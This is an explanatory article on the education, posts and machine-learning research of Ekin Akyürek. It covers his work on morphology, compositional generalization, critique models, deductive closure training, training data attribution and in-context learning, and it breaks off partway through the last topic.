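# Ekin Akyürek: career and research from Koç University to OpenAI

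## Education, posts and collaborators

Ekin Akyürek is a Turkish machine-learning researcher at OpenAI. He studied engineering and physics at Koç University in Istanbul and earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2025 under Jacob Andreas. Most of his papers are about how neural networks learn and generalize: how they handle words and sentences that weren't in their training data, which training texts they learned a fact from, and how they learn a new task from a few examples.

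A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its *parameters* are the numbers inside it that determine the result. A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict text, which lets it generate text too. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's prediction with the right answer, works out which way to change each parameter to reduce the error, and moves every parameter a small step that way. This method is called *gradient descent*. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset.

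A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. In MIT's *Study could lead to LLMs that are better at complex reasoning*, Akyürek said that once shipped, models "can't gain new skills or get better at a task" on their own. They can still adapt to a task from examples in the input, which is called *in-context learning*. For example, a model given three English words with their Turkish translations and then a fourth English word will usually continue with the fourth translation. This doesn't change the parameters, so the adaptation is lost when the examples are removed from the input.

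### Koç University and the visit to MIT

Akyürek writes on his homepage that he attended Izmir Science High School and won a bronze medal for Türkiye at the International Physics Olympiad. He then earned bachelor's degrees in electrical and electronics engineering and in physics at Koç. He dates both to 2019 in his profile at CSAIL, MIT's computer science and artificial intelligence laboratory.

At Koç he worked on natural language processing with Deniz Yuret in the KUIS AI Lab. Yuret's page *Ekin Akyürek, B.S. 2019* (2019) lists three pieces of software by his former student: Morse, which analyses the structure of words; KnetLayers, ready-made components for the deep-learning library Knet; and a new implementation of a published network for machine reasoning. All three use Julia, a programming language for numerical work.

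He spent part of his final undergraduate year as a visiting student at CSAIL. His hosts were John Fisher and Alan Edelman, a mathematician who co-created the Julia language. He worked with Fisher on efficient algorithms for Bayesian nonparametrics, a family of statistical models that can grow more complex as data arrive.

The project with Edelman concerned backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing the directions that gradient descent needs. It starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers, and textbooks usually derive it from the chain rule of calculus. Edelman, Akyürek and Wang (2024), in *Backpropagation through Back Substitution with a Backslash*, treat it as a system of linear equations instead. Each step of the computation depends only on earlier steps, so the matrix of the system is triangular, and one can solve it from the last unknown to the first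 by back substitution, a method from any first course in linear algebra. That turns out to be backpropagation. The whole gradient fits in one formula:

∇J = Mᵀ((I − L̃)ᵀ \ g)

Here g is the gradient of the error at the output, L̃ holds the derivatives of each intermediate result with respect to earlier ones, M links the parameters to the intermediate results, and I is the identity matrix. The backslash means "solve this system".

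The formula also makes it easy to see why people compute gradients backwards. For a chain of n layers with one parameter each, working forwards takes n(n − 1)/2 multiplications and working backwards takes 2n − 3. For 100 layers, that is 4,950 multiplications forwards and 197 backwards. In Julia, matrix entries can be operations as well as numbers, so after some setup the formula runs as a single typed line that looks almost exactly like the mathematics. This version doesn't make training faster. Edelman and his co-authors say it is mathematically equivalent to the usual ones, and they argue for it as a simpler way to understand the procedure.

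A short version of the paper, also called *Backpropagation through Back substitution with a Backslash*, appeared at a NeurIPS 2021 workshop on differentiable programming. The *SIAM Journal on Matrix Analysis and Applications* received the full paper in November 2022 and published it online on 5 February 2024, about five years after the visit.

### Doctorate, Google and OpenAI

Akyürek stayed at MIT for his doctorate, now working with Jacob Andreas. According to a speaker biography on the conference-video site Underline, written around the end of his second year, he studied neural networks with built-in biases towards human-like generalization, such as learning a word from one example. An MIT-Amazon fellowship and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab supported him for part of this time.

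He interned at Google twice. At Google Research, he worked with Kelvin Guu and Keith Hall on tracing a language model's facts back to its training data. At Google Brain, now part of Google DeepMind, he studied how in-context learning works, with Denny Zhou, Tengyu Ma and Dale Schuurmans as his mentors. Between November 2022 and July 2023, he presented or discussed the paper on in-context learning at six events, including one at his old laboratory at Koç and a philosophy of AI reading group at Oxford.

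MIT's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science dates Akyürek's doctoral thesis, *Inference-Time Learning Algorithms of Language Models*, to May 2025 (Akyurek, 2025).

By November 2025, Yuret's page listed Akyürek as a member of technical staff at OpenAI in San Francisco. As of April 2026, Akyürek calls himself a research scientist there and says he works on new reinforcement learning algorithms for training general-purpose agents. The two titles are compatible because OpenAI calls both researchers and engineers "member of technical staff". Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving its outputs a numerical reward, whereas ordinary training supplies the right answers. An agent here is a model that carries out a task over many steps.

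### Papers with Afra Feyza Akyürek

He had already used reinforcement learning in a 2023 paper with his wife, Afra Feyza Akyürek, a language-technology researcher then at Boston University. They have written at least three papers together, each with her as first author. Their shared surname can make citations ambiguous. For example, "Akyürek et al., 2023" in the reference list of their 2024 paper is a paper of hers that he did not co-author.

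The earliest of the three, *Subspace Regularizers for Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning* (Afra Feyza Akyürek, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues, 2021), describes a way to add new categories to a trained image classifier from one to five pictures each, without going back to the original training data. Just continuing the training damages the old categories and fits the new ones too closely to their few pictures. In the classifier's last layer, each category has its own list of weights. The method freezes the rest of the network, penalizes changes to the old lists, and pulls each new list towards combinations of the old ones, on the reasoning that useful visual features are mostly common to many categories. It beat more specialized methods by up to 22% on miniImageNet, a standard image collection. A variant also used the categories' names, from which a program can infer, for instance, that a white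 wolf probably resembles an arctic fox more than a snorkel. This improved results by up to another 2%.

#### RL4F: a small critic for a large model

In *RL4F*, Afra Feyza Akyürek, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to criticise the answers of a much larger one. By then, the largest models were available mainly through company interfaces, so most researchers could send them text but could not fine-tune them. Good written criticism often helps such a model correct its answer, but having people write it is slow and expensive.

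One of their examples is a plan for putting soap in a dishwasher: open the door, grab some dish soap, put the soap in the dispenser. A human critic points out that the dispenser must be opened first, and the corrected plan adds that step.

Their critic was T5-large, with 770 million parameters. The model under criticism was OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion, and its parameters never changed. Training had two stages:

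1. The authors fine-tuned the critic on example criticisms. People had written these for the planning and summarizing tasks, and a program generated them for a third task, sorting words alphabetically.
2. They then switched to reinforcement learning. The critic generated a criticism of GPT-3's first answer, GPT-3 generated a revised answer, and the similarity between the revision and a reference answer became the critic's reward.

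The second stage favours whatever wording improves GPT-3's answers. In the sorting task, GPT-3 alone sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly. With advice from a critic that had only the first stage of training, it sorted 38.9% correctly, because the synthetic criticisms did not match GPT-3's actual mistakes. With advice from a critic that had completed both stages, it sorted 66.1% correctly.

The paper reports a relative improvement of up to 10% on text-similarity scores over other sources of criticism. In planning, the word-overlap score with the reference plan rose from 19.4 out of 100 with the first-stage critic to 22.1. Criticisms written by people scored 40.7, so most of the possible gain remained. The sorting result also looks weaker compared with the simplest alternative, sending GPT-3 the fixed sentence "Improve the answer." That scored 65.9%, a difference of about two lists on a test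 of 1,000. The trained critic did better over repeated rounds, producing up to seven further corrections, while the fixed sentence occasionally led GPT-3 to scramble a list that was already right.

These results apply to the models of 2023. In the tests, only the largest GPT-3 model could use criticism at all, and much stronger models have since replaced it.

#### Deductive Closure Training

*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024), by Afra Feyza Akyürek, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues, also improves a model with generated text, but the model generates the text itself and its parameters change. A language model may fail to say how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died, yet answer correctly once the input includes the years 1889 and 1977. It can infer the answer from those premises, but training on them did not store the conclusion. The method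 is meant to bring a model closer to the deductive closure of a set of statements, which is everything that follows from them.

The model starts from seed statements, generates statements that each seed implies or contradicts, and assigns every statement, including the seed, a probability of being true. A program then looks for the most probable way to label them all true or false, given that if a seed is true, its implications must be true and its contradictions false. Finally, the authors fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true.

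Take a pair of statements from the paper, with invented probabilities. The seed is "Emperor Meiji was the first emperor of modern Japan", to which the model gives a 0.9 chance of being true. The generated contradiction is "Emperor Meiji was the last Japanese emperor", at 0.6. Judged one at a time, both would pass as true. Judged together, they allow three labellings:

| Seed | Contradiction | Probability |
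|---|---|---|
| true | false | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 |
| false | true | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 |
| false | false | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 |

The first is selected, so the fine-tuning data will include the seed. For fact-checking tasks, the data will also include the second statement, labeled "false". If the two starting probabilities were swapped, the seed would be labeled false. This is how the method can correct a model's errors when nobody has checked the seeds. If the seeds come from a trusted source, the method fixes them as true and keeps only what is consistent with them.

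In a simplified version of the method, a model provably becomes more accurate by training on its own output, for any question that meets two conditions. The generated seed answers must be right with at least some probability p, and seeing a right one must multiply the model's chance of answering correctly by at least 1/p on average. If the seeds are right 80% of the time, a correct seed must raise that chance by a factor of at least 1.25 on average. Experiments are needed to determine how many real questions meet both conditions.

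The experiments used Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, on three tests. In CREAK, the model marks claims true or false. MQuAKE inserts new facts, many deliberately counterfactual, and the model answers questions that depend on the consequences of those facts. In the Reversal Curse test, a model trained on "A is B" has to give the reverse. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Best rival method | Deductive Closure Training |
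|---|---|---|
| CREAK, no labelled seeds | 71.7 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE, 10 new facts | 15.3 | 41.7 |
| MQuAKE, 1,000 new facts | 11.4 | 12.3 |
| Reversal, child to parent | 7.1 | 48.3 |
| Reversal, person to description | 27.0 | 10.7 |
| Reversal, description to person | 3.0 | 15.7 |

The authors report gains of 3 to 26% with external seeds, and the 26% matches the gap for ten new facts in MQuAKE. With a thousand facts the advantage almost disappears, although a variant that generates more kinds of statements did somewhat better, at 15.4. A rival method won one of the reversal tests but lost much of its accuracy in the original direction.

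CREAK is the more convincing case. The process started from about a hundred model-generated claims, and accuracy was only 77.5% without the logical check, so the check accounts for roughly half of the gain. The model also contradicted itself less often. It marked both claims as true in 19.2% of pairs such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland", down from 34.4%.

The authors ran all of these tests in English and followed implications only one step from each seed. They also warn that the method works just as well on false seeds and could train a model to produce coherent misinformation.

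## Turkish word analysis and compositional generalization

While still an undergraduate in Yuret's laboratory, Akyürek helped build a program that works out the grammar of each word in a sentence. This is hard in Turkish, where word endings carry a lot of information. *Masalı*, for example, has three readings, and a reader needs the surrounding words to choose between them:

| Phrase | Meaning | Lemma | Features |
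|---|---|---|---|
| masalı yaz | write the tale | masal (tale) | noun, singular, no possessor, accusative |
| babamın masalı | my father's tale | masal (tale) | noun, singular, third-person possessor, nominative |
| mavi masalı oda | room with a blue table | masa (table) | noun, singular, no possessor, nominative; then adjective, "with" |

The *lemma* is the dictionary form of the word, and the features together make up its *tag*. In "room with a blue table", *masalı* needs two groups of features because its ending turns a noun into an adjective. Both groups matter because the adjective describes the room as having a table, while *mavi* (blue) describes the table.

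Earlier programs for Turkish usually used hand-written rules to list every possible analysis of a word, then a statistical model to pick one. In *Morphological analysis using a sequence decoder*, Akyürek, Dayanık and Yuret (2018) replaced both steps with a single neural network, Morse, which needs no rules or dictionary. Akyürek and Erenay Dayanık contributed equally to the paper, which came out in its final form in 2019.

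Morse has three encoders, which are networks that condense their input into a list of numbers:

- The word encoder reads the word letter by letter.
- The context encoder reads the whole sentence in both directions.
- The output encoder reads the features that Morse has already given to the previous two words. In *babamın masalı*, the genitive ending of *babamın* ("my father's") makes the possessive reading of *masalı* more likely.

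A decoder then uses these numbers to generate the analysis one item at a time. For "my father's tale" it produces the letters m, a, s, a, l, and then the features noun, singular, third-person possessor, nominative. The sequence can be any length, so it can include a second group of features.

### Rare tags

Some other neural systems treated each complete tag as one label, so what they learned about "noun, singular, accusative" did not help them with "noun, plural, accusative". This wastes data because many tags share features. The Finnish dataset in the paper has 2,243 different tags made from only 93 features. Morse can also produce a tag that was missing from its training data by combining features that appeared there separately, which a whole-tag classifier cannot do.

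Trained on 100 Swedish sentences, Morse predicted 62.45% of the tags correctly, compared with 29.47% for a model that predicts a fixed set of features and 15.11% for an earlier whole-tag classifier. The gap narrowed with more data. On the full Danish dataset, Morse scored 92.68% and the whole-tag classifier 91.79%.

Those systems differed from Morse in other ways, so Akyürek and colleagues also compared two versions of their own model that differed only in the decoder. The Hungarian test had 108 tokens (words or punctuation marks) whose tags were absent from the training data. The version with separate features tagged 22 of them correctly (20.37%), and the whole-tag version tagged none correctly. Over the whole Hungarian test, their accuracies work out to about 75% and 72%, respectively. Morse beat the two earlier systems by more than 20 points with 1,000 Hungarian sentences, so most of that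 lead probably came from something other than the separate features. In Portuguese, which has simpler word forms, the whole-tag version did slightly better on the most frequent tags, at 93.04% against 92.25%.

Producing the lemma and the tag together also lowered Morse's score when training data were scarce. A version that produced only tags scored 66.19% with the 100 Swedish sentences, almost four points more than the full model. With large training sets, the difference was small or absent.

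### The TrMor2018 dataset

Akyürek and his coauthors also needed a better Turkish test set. One existing set had only 862 tokens, too few to distinguish between good systems. A larger one had about 19,000, but its sentences also appeared in the training data.

Their new dataset, TrMor2018, has 460,669 tokens in 34,673 sentences. An older program labelled the text, and annotators then checked it several times and used scripts to correct systematic errors. To measure the remaining noise, two people independently labelled 2,090 of the sentences by hand, and a third settled their disagreements. The dataset's labels differed from these hand labels on 4.4% of tokens.

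Morse got both lemma and tag right for 97.67% of the test tokens, which is higher than the 95.6% agreement between the dataset's labels and the hand-tagged subset. This can happen because the training and test labels came from the same process, so if Morse learns a systematic error in the labels, repeating that error is scored as correct. Context helped less than the *masalı* example might suggest, since a version of Morse given only the letters of each word scored 96.72%.

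Hand-written rules still had some value. When Morse chose from a rule-based analyser's list instead of generating its own analysis, accuracy rose to 98.59%.

### A translation table inside the network

A new tag made from familiar features requires a simple form of *compositional generalization*, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. People do this constantly, as when someone who has just learned a new verb follows an instruction to do it twice. The standard networks of the time often failed at this, and Akyürek worked on the problem with Andreas after moving to MIT.

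A common test is SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018. A model translates commands such as "turn left twice and jump" into a series of actions. In one version, *jump* appears only on its own in the training data but within longer commands in the test, where an ordinary network scores 0%.

Akyürek and Andreas (2021), in *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling*, trace such failures to networks mixing word meaning with sentence structure. In Colors, a test with 14 training examples, the invented word *zup* stands for a yellow dot and first appears alone. An ordinary network learns that *zup* means yellow, but also that yellow belongs in outputs of length one, so it produces other colours when *zup* appears in a longer input.

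Their remedy is to give the decoder a table of word-to-word translations. At each step, the network can generate an output word in the usual way or look one up. The probability of output word w is

p(w) = g · p_write(w) + (1 − g) · Σⱼ αⱼ L(xⱼ, w)

Here p_write is the ordinary prediction, and g, between 0 and 1, is the weight the network gives it. The term αⱼ is the share of attention on input word xⱼ at this step, and L(xⱼ, w) is the table's entry for translating xⱼ as w.

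Suppose the network is translating "Saturn" into Chinese, and the word appeared once in its training data. Take invented values of 0.1 for g, 0.9 for the attention on "Saturn" and 1 for the table entry for 土星 (Saturn). The table then contributes (1 − 0.1) × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81 to the probability of the right word, even if the ordinary prediction gives a higher probability to 地球 (Earth), which is much more frequent in the training data.

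The table is filled in before the network is trained. The simplest rule pairs an input word with an output word if each appears only when the other does. This rule is loosened slightly so that *bless* and *blessed* can share a meaning, and very common function words are filtered out. Three more complex methods did worse on a version of SCAN that tests "around right". In its training data, *around* appears with *left*, so those methods linked *around* to the action of turning left. Networks using those methods' tables scored 2% or less, compared with 95% for the simple rule's table.

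The table below gives the percentage of exactly correct outputs. COGS tests semantic parsing, the task of converting an English sentence into a logical formula that expresses its meaning. GECA, an earlier method by Andreas, creates extra training examples by recombining fragments of existing ones.

| Test | Ordinary network | GECA | With translation table (simple rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | 0 | 41 | 79 |
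| SCAN, jump | 0 | 100 | 92 |
| SCAN, around right | 9 | 98 | 95 |
| COGS | 51 | 48 | 82 |

The network nearly matched people on Colors, where they score 81%. GECA was better on SCAN. On COGS, a simpler method achieves part of the gain, since a network that can just copy words from input to output reaches 66%.

The table has to be built before training. When the network learned it from scratch, the COGS score was only 56%. An ordinary network can already fit the COGS training data perfectly, so training does little to steer the network toward a good table.

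The method also slightly improved real translation. On a small English-Chinese dataset, the best version of the table raised BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation, from 24.2 to 25.5. On sentences containing a word seen only once in training, the score rose from 17.5 to 19.6.

A word table can't supply new sentence structures. On COGS, the model scores 96% when a familiar word appears in a new role, but 0 to 1% on the three kinds of test that require new structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than in training.

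### LexSym

The next method changes the training data, not the network. In *Compositionality as Lexical Symmetry* (2022), Akyürek and Andreas look for word swaps that turn one correct example into another.

If a picture contains one yellow object and one green object, the answer to "How many green objects are there?" is "1". Swapping the two colours in both the picture and the question still leaves one object of each colour, so the answer to the new question, "How many yellow objects are there?", is also "1".

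The exchange has to go both ways, because only replacing green with yellow leaves two yellow objects in the picture and makes the answer "1" wrong. This example shows how simple replacement, which was already a common way to make extra training data, can introduce errors.

The paper proves that such swaps are safe when an example's correctness depends only on each symbol's type (colour word, verb and so on) and on which symbols share a meaning. A swap that preserves both turns a correct example into another correct example, because it changes nothing that correctness depends on. This holds even if the grammar that combines the words is unknown.

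The condition is doing a lot of work, though. One can make any dataset satisfy it by giving every symbol its own type, but then there is nothing to swap. The method therefore depends on finding a useful list of types and meanings, and a program has to estimate that list from the data:

1. It finds words and symbols that often occur together, such as *baked* and the logical symbol *bake*.
2. It gives two words the same type if they occur in the same surroundings.
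3. It swaps words of the same type, together with their meanings, while the network trains.

This turns "A cake was stabbed by Scarlett" into "A cake was baked by Scarlett", with the matching formula. It also turns "The teacher hunted Emma" into "The bun hunted Emma", which is silly but has the right formula. The theorem doesn't cover mistakes in the estimated list.

For pictures, another network first turns each image into a 16 × 16 grid of codes, which the program can then match with words. The picture test used CLEVR-CoGenT, where cubes and cylinders each have their own set of colours in training and exchange sets in the test. Swapping raised accuracy from 73.3% to 85.9%, compared with 78.8% for the best earlier system. Plain replacement reached 84.4%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on swapping in both directions. The two-way swap helped most with counting questions, as expected from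 the example above. On the ordinary CLEVR test, which has no such colour shift, swapping lowered accuracy slightly, from 93.6% to 92.0%.

On COGS, swapping symbols raised the accuracy of a network with copying from 66% to 81%, about the same as with the translation table. Plain replacement did equally well, and specialized systems scored 98 to 99%. The swapping method only exchanges single symbols, so it can't create examples longer than those in the training data.

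These results are from the January 2022 version. The final version, *LexSym* (Akyürek and Andreas, 2023), adds two instruction-following tests, SCAN and Alchemy, and reports matching or beating the best task-specific models on all four tests, including COGS. *LexSym* won an Area Chair Award for lexical semantics at the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Toronto, where Akyürek and Andreas were scheduled to present it orally on 11 July.

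### Prompting a large model instead

By then, Akyürek had also worked on *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli et al., 2022), which needed neither a new architecture nor extra training data. The paper used Codex, an OpenAI language model for code, without changing its parameters. Akyürek was the third of eight authors, most of them at Google, and the paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2023.

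It builds on *least-to-most prompting*, in which a model splits a problem into easier ones and solves them in order. With 14 worked examples in the input, this had already solved 99.7% of SCAN. But SCAN has only about 20 words, and "walk twice" always means the same thing there. CFQ, the main test in the new paper, asks for database queries that answer English questions about films and people. Its vocabulary is far larger, and the right translation of a phrase like "art director" depends on the rest of the question. The authors extended the method in three steps:

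1. A series of prompts gets the model to break the question into its grammatical parts.
2. A program picks between 4 and 35 worked examples that cover those parts, from a pool of 1,000.
3. The model translates a series of simpler questions, such as "What was directed by M3", before the full one. Each answer stays in the input for the next.

The method scored 95.0% on CFQ, compared with 90.9% for the best earlier system, which had an architecture designed for learning grammar, and 49.5% for a fine-tuned general model with 3 billion parameters. The method's pool of examples was about 1% of the usual training data. On COGS it scored 99.2%, just behind the 99.5% of a model fine-tuned with data augmentation, which adds generated examples to the training data.

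These results greatly weakened the practical case for special architectures and data augmentation, because a general model could now match or beat them on their own tests. Much of this performance came from the model itself. On a sample from one part of CFQ, Codex scored 80.8% with worked examples alone, 87.2% when it also wrote out intermediate steps, and 94.4% with the full method.

Still, people had put a good deal of structure into the prompts. They designed the grammatical steps for each dataset, picked 89 examples for COGS by hand, and spent about an hour giving 52 database relations readable names. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) had taken the opposite position in its title a few months earlier. The two positions are closer than they look, because the prompts of Drozdov and colleagues make the language model parse the input before translating it.

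The 1% figure also excludes Codex's earlier training data, which could have included some of the test answers. The researchers doubt that memory explains the result, since prompting the same model with plain examples worked much worse than the full method. But training a network on the 14 examples in Colors is a different problem, and the translation table and LexSym remain useful for studying what a network can learn from a small dataset alone.

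SCAN, COGS and CFQ are of little use for measuring the strong models of 2025 and 2026, because the best scores had reached 100%, 99.5% and 95% respectively by 2022, and newer models may have seen these public datasets in training. A good score on one such test also does not reliably predict a good score on another. A comparison of six kinds of model on four datasets found that the models' rankings generally differed from one dataset to another.

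Researchers still use the tests on smaller networks. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) cites *LexSym*, although its reference list credits the paper to an "Emre Alp Akyürek". In later work on counterfactual tasks, Akyürek took up a harder question for large models, which is whether a skill still works when the rules of a familiar task change.

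## Two Google projects: tracing facts and explaining in-context learning

The doubt about whether Codex had memorized its test answers is part of the more general problem of tracing a model's answer to the training texts it came from. Akyürek worked on this problem at Google, and on how a model learns from examples in its input. A paper on each came out in 2022.

### Finding where a model learned a fact

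*Training data attribution* methods estimate which training examples caused a given model output. Most earlier work had used these methods on classifiers. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022), Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues applied them to *fact tracing*, which means finding the training examples that taught a model a particular fact. They call a training example that states the fact a *proponent*.

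To score a method, one has to know the true source of each fact. For an ordinary language model nobody does, because its training data may state the same fact hundreds of times. The authors got around this by teaching a model new facts themselves:

1. They asked mT5-base, a multilingual Google model, to fill in missing names in sentences about some 31,000 facts.
2. They fine-tuned it on more than a million examples made from Wikipedia sentences, also with names missing. These came from TREx, a collection that lists the facts each sentence states.
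3. They asked the questions again and kept the facts that the model had newly learned. For these, the right answer was outside its top three guesses before fine-tuning and was its first guess afterwards.

In the FTRACE-TREX benchmark, the sentences that state a newly learned fact count as its true proponents. The benchmark has two weaknesses. The model may already have been close to predicting a fact correctly, so that a small update from any sentence was enough. It may also have inferred the fact from another one, such as Obama's birth in Hawaii from his birth in Honolulu.

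Akyürek and his colleagues therefore added FTRACE-SYNTH, which links invented entities at random, as in "entity-3300 was written in entity-CMXCVII", so the model can't know or infer the facts beforehand. Each entity has four spellings, with Arabic or Roman numerals, so that a question and its proponents share fewer words. mT5-base answered none of these questions before fine-tuning and 81% afterwards.

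### Three ways to rank the training data

The first method, TracIn, uses gradients. A gradient lists how the error on an example changes with each parameter. For a training example z and a question q, the score is the dot product of their gradients:

TracIn(z, q) = ∇L(q) · ∇L(z)

Here L is the error, and the method adds up the scores from several saved stages of training. A positive score means that a training step on z would also reduce the error on q.

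Some examples have large gradients whatever the question, so they can rank above the relevant ones. Suppose the question's gradient is (1, 0), a relevant example's is (1, 0) and an unrelated example's is (3, 4). The dot products are 1 and 3, so the unrelated example ranks first. Dividing each gradient by its length changes the scores to 1 and 0.6, which puts the relevant example first.

Embedding similarity compares the network's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes for an input. Two texts score highly if they produce similar activations. This takes less compute than comparing gradients but has less theoretical support. BM25, a standard formula from search engines, does not use the model. It counts the words that the question and the training text share, giving rare words more weight.

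Running TracIn on every training example would have taken too much computation, so the researchers ranked a few hundred candidates per question. These included all the true proponents, the top 100 results from BM25, 100 random examples with the right answer and 100 other random examples. The attribution methods had fewer wrong candidates to rank than in a full search, so their scores are upper limits on how well they would do in one.

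The main measure was *mean reciprocal rank*, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first true proponent. If the first true proponents for three questions are at ranks 1, 4 and 2, the score is (1 + 1/4 + 1/2) / 3 = 0.58. The table also gives recall, the share of all true proponents that are in the top ten, and precision, the share of the top ten that are true proponents. For real facts, the table shows the better of the model's scores before and after fine-tuning.

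| Method | Real facts: reciprocal rank | Real facts: recall | Synthetic facts: reciprocal rank | Synthetic facts: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.78 | 60.9% | 0.88 | 52.0% |
| TracIn | 0.62 | 57.5% | 1.00 | 99.5% |
| Embedding similarity | 0.64 | 57.9% | 1.00 | 97.1% |
| TracIn and embeddings combined | 0.68 | 61.7% | 1.00 | 98.1% |

On real facts, BM25, which counts shared words, beat both families of attribution methods without any tuning, although combining the two families gave slightly better recall. The attribution methods had been carefully tuned. Without normalization, for instance, TracIn's reciprocal rank fell by up to 0.33. On synthetic facts the attribution methods did better than BM25, but that lead is less certain because the attribution scores are upper limits.

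Akyürek and colleagues attribute part of the difference to *saturation*. When a model already answers a question well, its error is close to zero, and so is its gradient, which leaves TracIn almost nothing to compare. Real facts are prone to this because mT5's original training data included all of Wikipedia. The influence may also be spread over many similar sentences, so that each one gives only a weak signal.

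All of this comes from a single model, mT5-base, and the authors warn that other architectures or training data could give substantially different results.

### Stating a fact and causing an answer

The benchmark assumes that a model learned a fact from the sentences that state it. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) tested this by removing sentences and retraining. Their attribution method approximates a network with a simpler linear model, for which statisticians can calculate the effect of removing one example with a formula. It randomly compresses the gradients to save memory.

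With mT5-small, TRAK had a reciprocal rank of 0.42 on FTRACE-TREX, compared with 0.09 for TracIn and 0.77 for BM25. But removing TRAK's top-ranked sentences before fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the test facts by 34%, while removing BM25's lowered it by 10% and removing the true proponents lowered it by 12%.

The model still answered most of the questions when no remaining sentence was supposed to state the fact. It might have combined two other facts, such as the largest pyramid being in Giza and Giza being in Egypt. It might also have learned a pattern, since a sentence calling a person from Bulgaria "Bulgarian" helps with the word for a person from Korea. Park and colleagues conclude that TRAK's low score is a fault of the benchmark. My conclusion is narrower. I think FTRACE-TREX is a reasonable test of whether a method finds evidence for a fact, but a poor one of whether it finds what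 caused an answer.

*FASTTRACK* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2024) focuses on finding training texts that support a fact. The method sorts the texts into clusters and has a language model label each cluster with keywords. For each question, a program picks the clusters with matching keywords, and a language model judges whether each text in them supports the fact. On FTRACE-TREX with a pool of 10,000 texts, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.72, compared with 0.40 for BM25 and 0.02 for TracIn. FASTTRACK never examines the model that gave the answer, so it can't show which of several supporting texts affected that model.

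### Attribution at pretraining scale

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, the main stage of a language model's training. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues searched all the pretraining data of a model with 8 billion parameters, about 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their method, TrackStar, compares normalized gradients, as TracIn does, and adds further corrections. The compressed gradients alone took up 87 terabytes.

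BM25 was again better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, with a reciprocal rank of 0.687 against 0.338. To measure influence, the researchers gave the model one extra training step on a retrieved passage. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11 percentage points on average, and BM25's by 0.83. As models grew and trained for longer, the passages that influenced them were more likely to state the fact.

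The study also shows how much a small candidate set can inflate a method's score. In the study's replication, TRAK had a reciprocal rank of 0.401 with about 300 wrong candidates per question, and 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million sentences.

By 2025, researchers could search far more text for exact matches. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) match a model's answer word for word against 4.6 trillion training tokens in about 4.5 seconds. They warn that a match does not show the text caused the answer, and they consider gradient-based influence methods intractable for data of that size.

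The main difficulty is testing causal claims, because the direct test is to retrain the model without the data. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) avoids gradients by learning small changes to a model's activations that imitate training on different subsets of the data. It reports better predictions than the strongest earlier methods at more than 12 times the speed, but its pretraining tests stop at 1.38 billion parameters. *GRASP* (2026) mainly tests a model with 50 million parameters. Software is less of an obstacle, since the open-source library *Bergson* (2026) can collect gradients from models with 12 billion parameters.

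Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *DATE-LM* that no method was best across data selection, filtering of harmful text and fact tracing, and that simple alternatives sometimes did as well as attribution. For fact tracing, they paraphrased texts so that shared words would be less of a clue.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts and changing one feature of the data at a time. When the number of documents stating each fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of those documents that TRAK found fell from about 90% to below 10%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the question brought that share close to zero.

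They trace much of the problem to the usual error measure, cross-entropy. If the model gives the correct next token probability p, then

gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

A token predicted with 98% confidence therefore keeps only 2% of its log-odds gradient. This effect is closely related to saturation and can hide the token that states the fact. Removing the training examples TRAK chose on FTRACE-TREX lowered accuracy by 8% with the earlier gradients and by 40% with log-odds gradients. Park and colleagues had reported 34% for the original TRAK in a similar test, so the improvement may be smaller than it appears.

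The measured influence of training data also depends on when in training it is measured. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that the most influential kinds of data changed during training in all 18 versions of the Pythia model studied, so a method that uses only the final parameters can miss data that mattered early on. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) add that data that helped a model in the past may not help it next. They want attribution to be judged by whether it chooses better training data than filters that need less compute, with total compute held equal.

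### A small model inside the activations

In his other Google project, Akyürek studied how a network with fixed parameters can learn from its input. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) hypothesized that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can hold a much smaller model in its activations and train that model on the examples in its input as it processes them. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2023.

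They tested this on linear regression, where the task is to find weights w whose dot product with x gives the right y. Each input sequence contained up to 40 pairs of x and y, generated from its own random weights. Because the weights changed with each sequence, the transformer could not store them in its parameters and had to work them out from the examples.

The authors first proved that a transformer can carry out two textbook methods. In one, a fixed number of layers performs a step of gradient descent:

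w′ = w − 2α[(w · x − y)x + λw]

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and λ is a penalty on large weights. If x has d entries, the transformer needs a hidden size of O(d), so the number of values it holds at each position grows in proportion to d.

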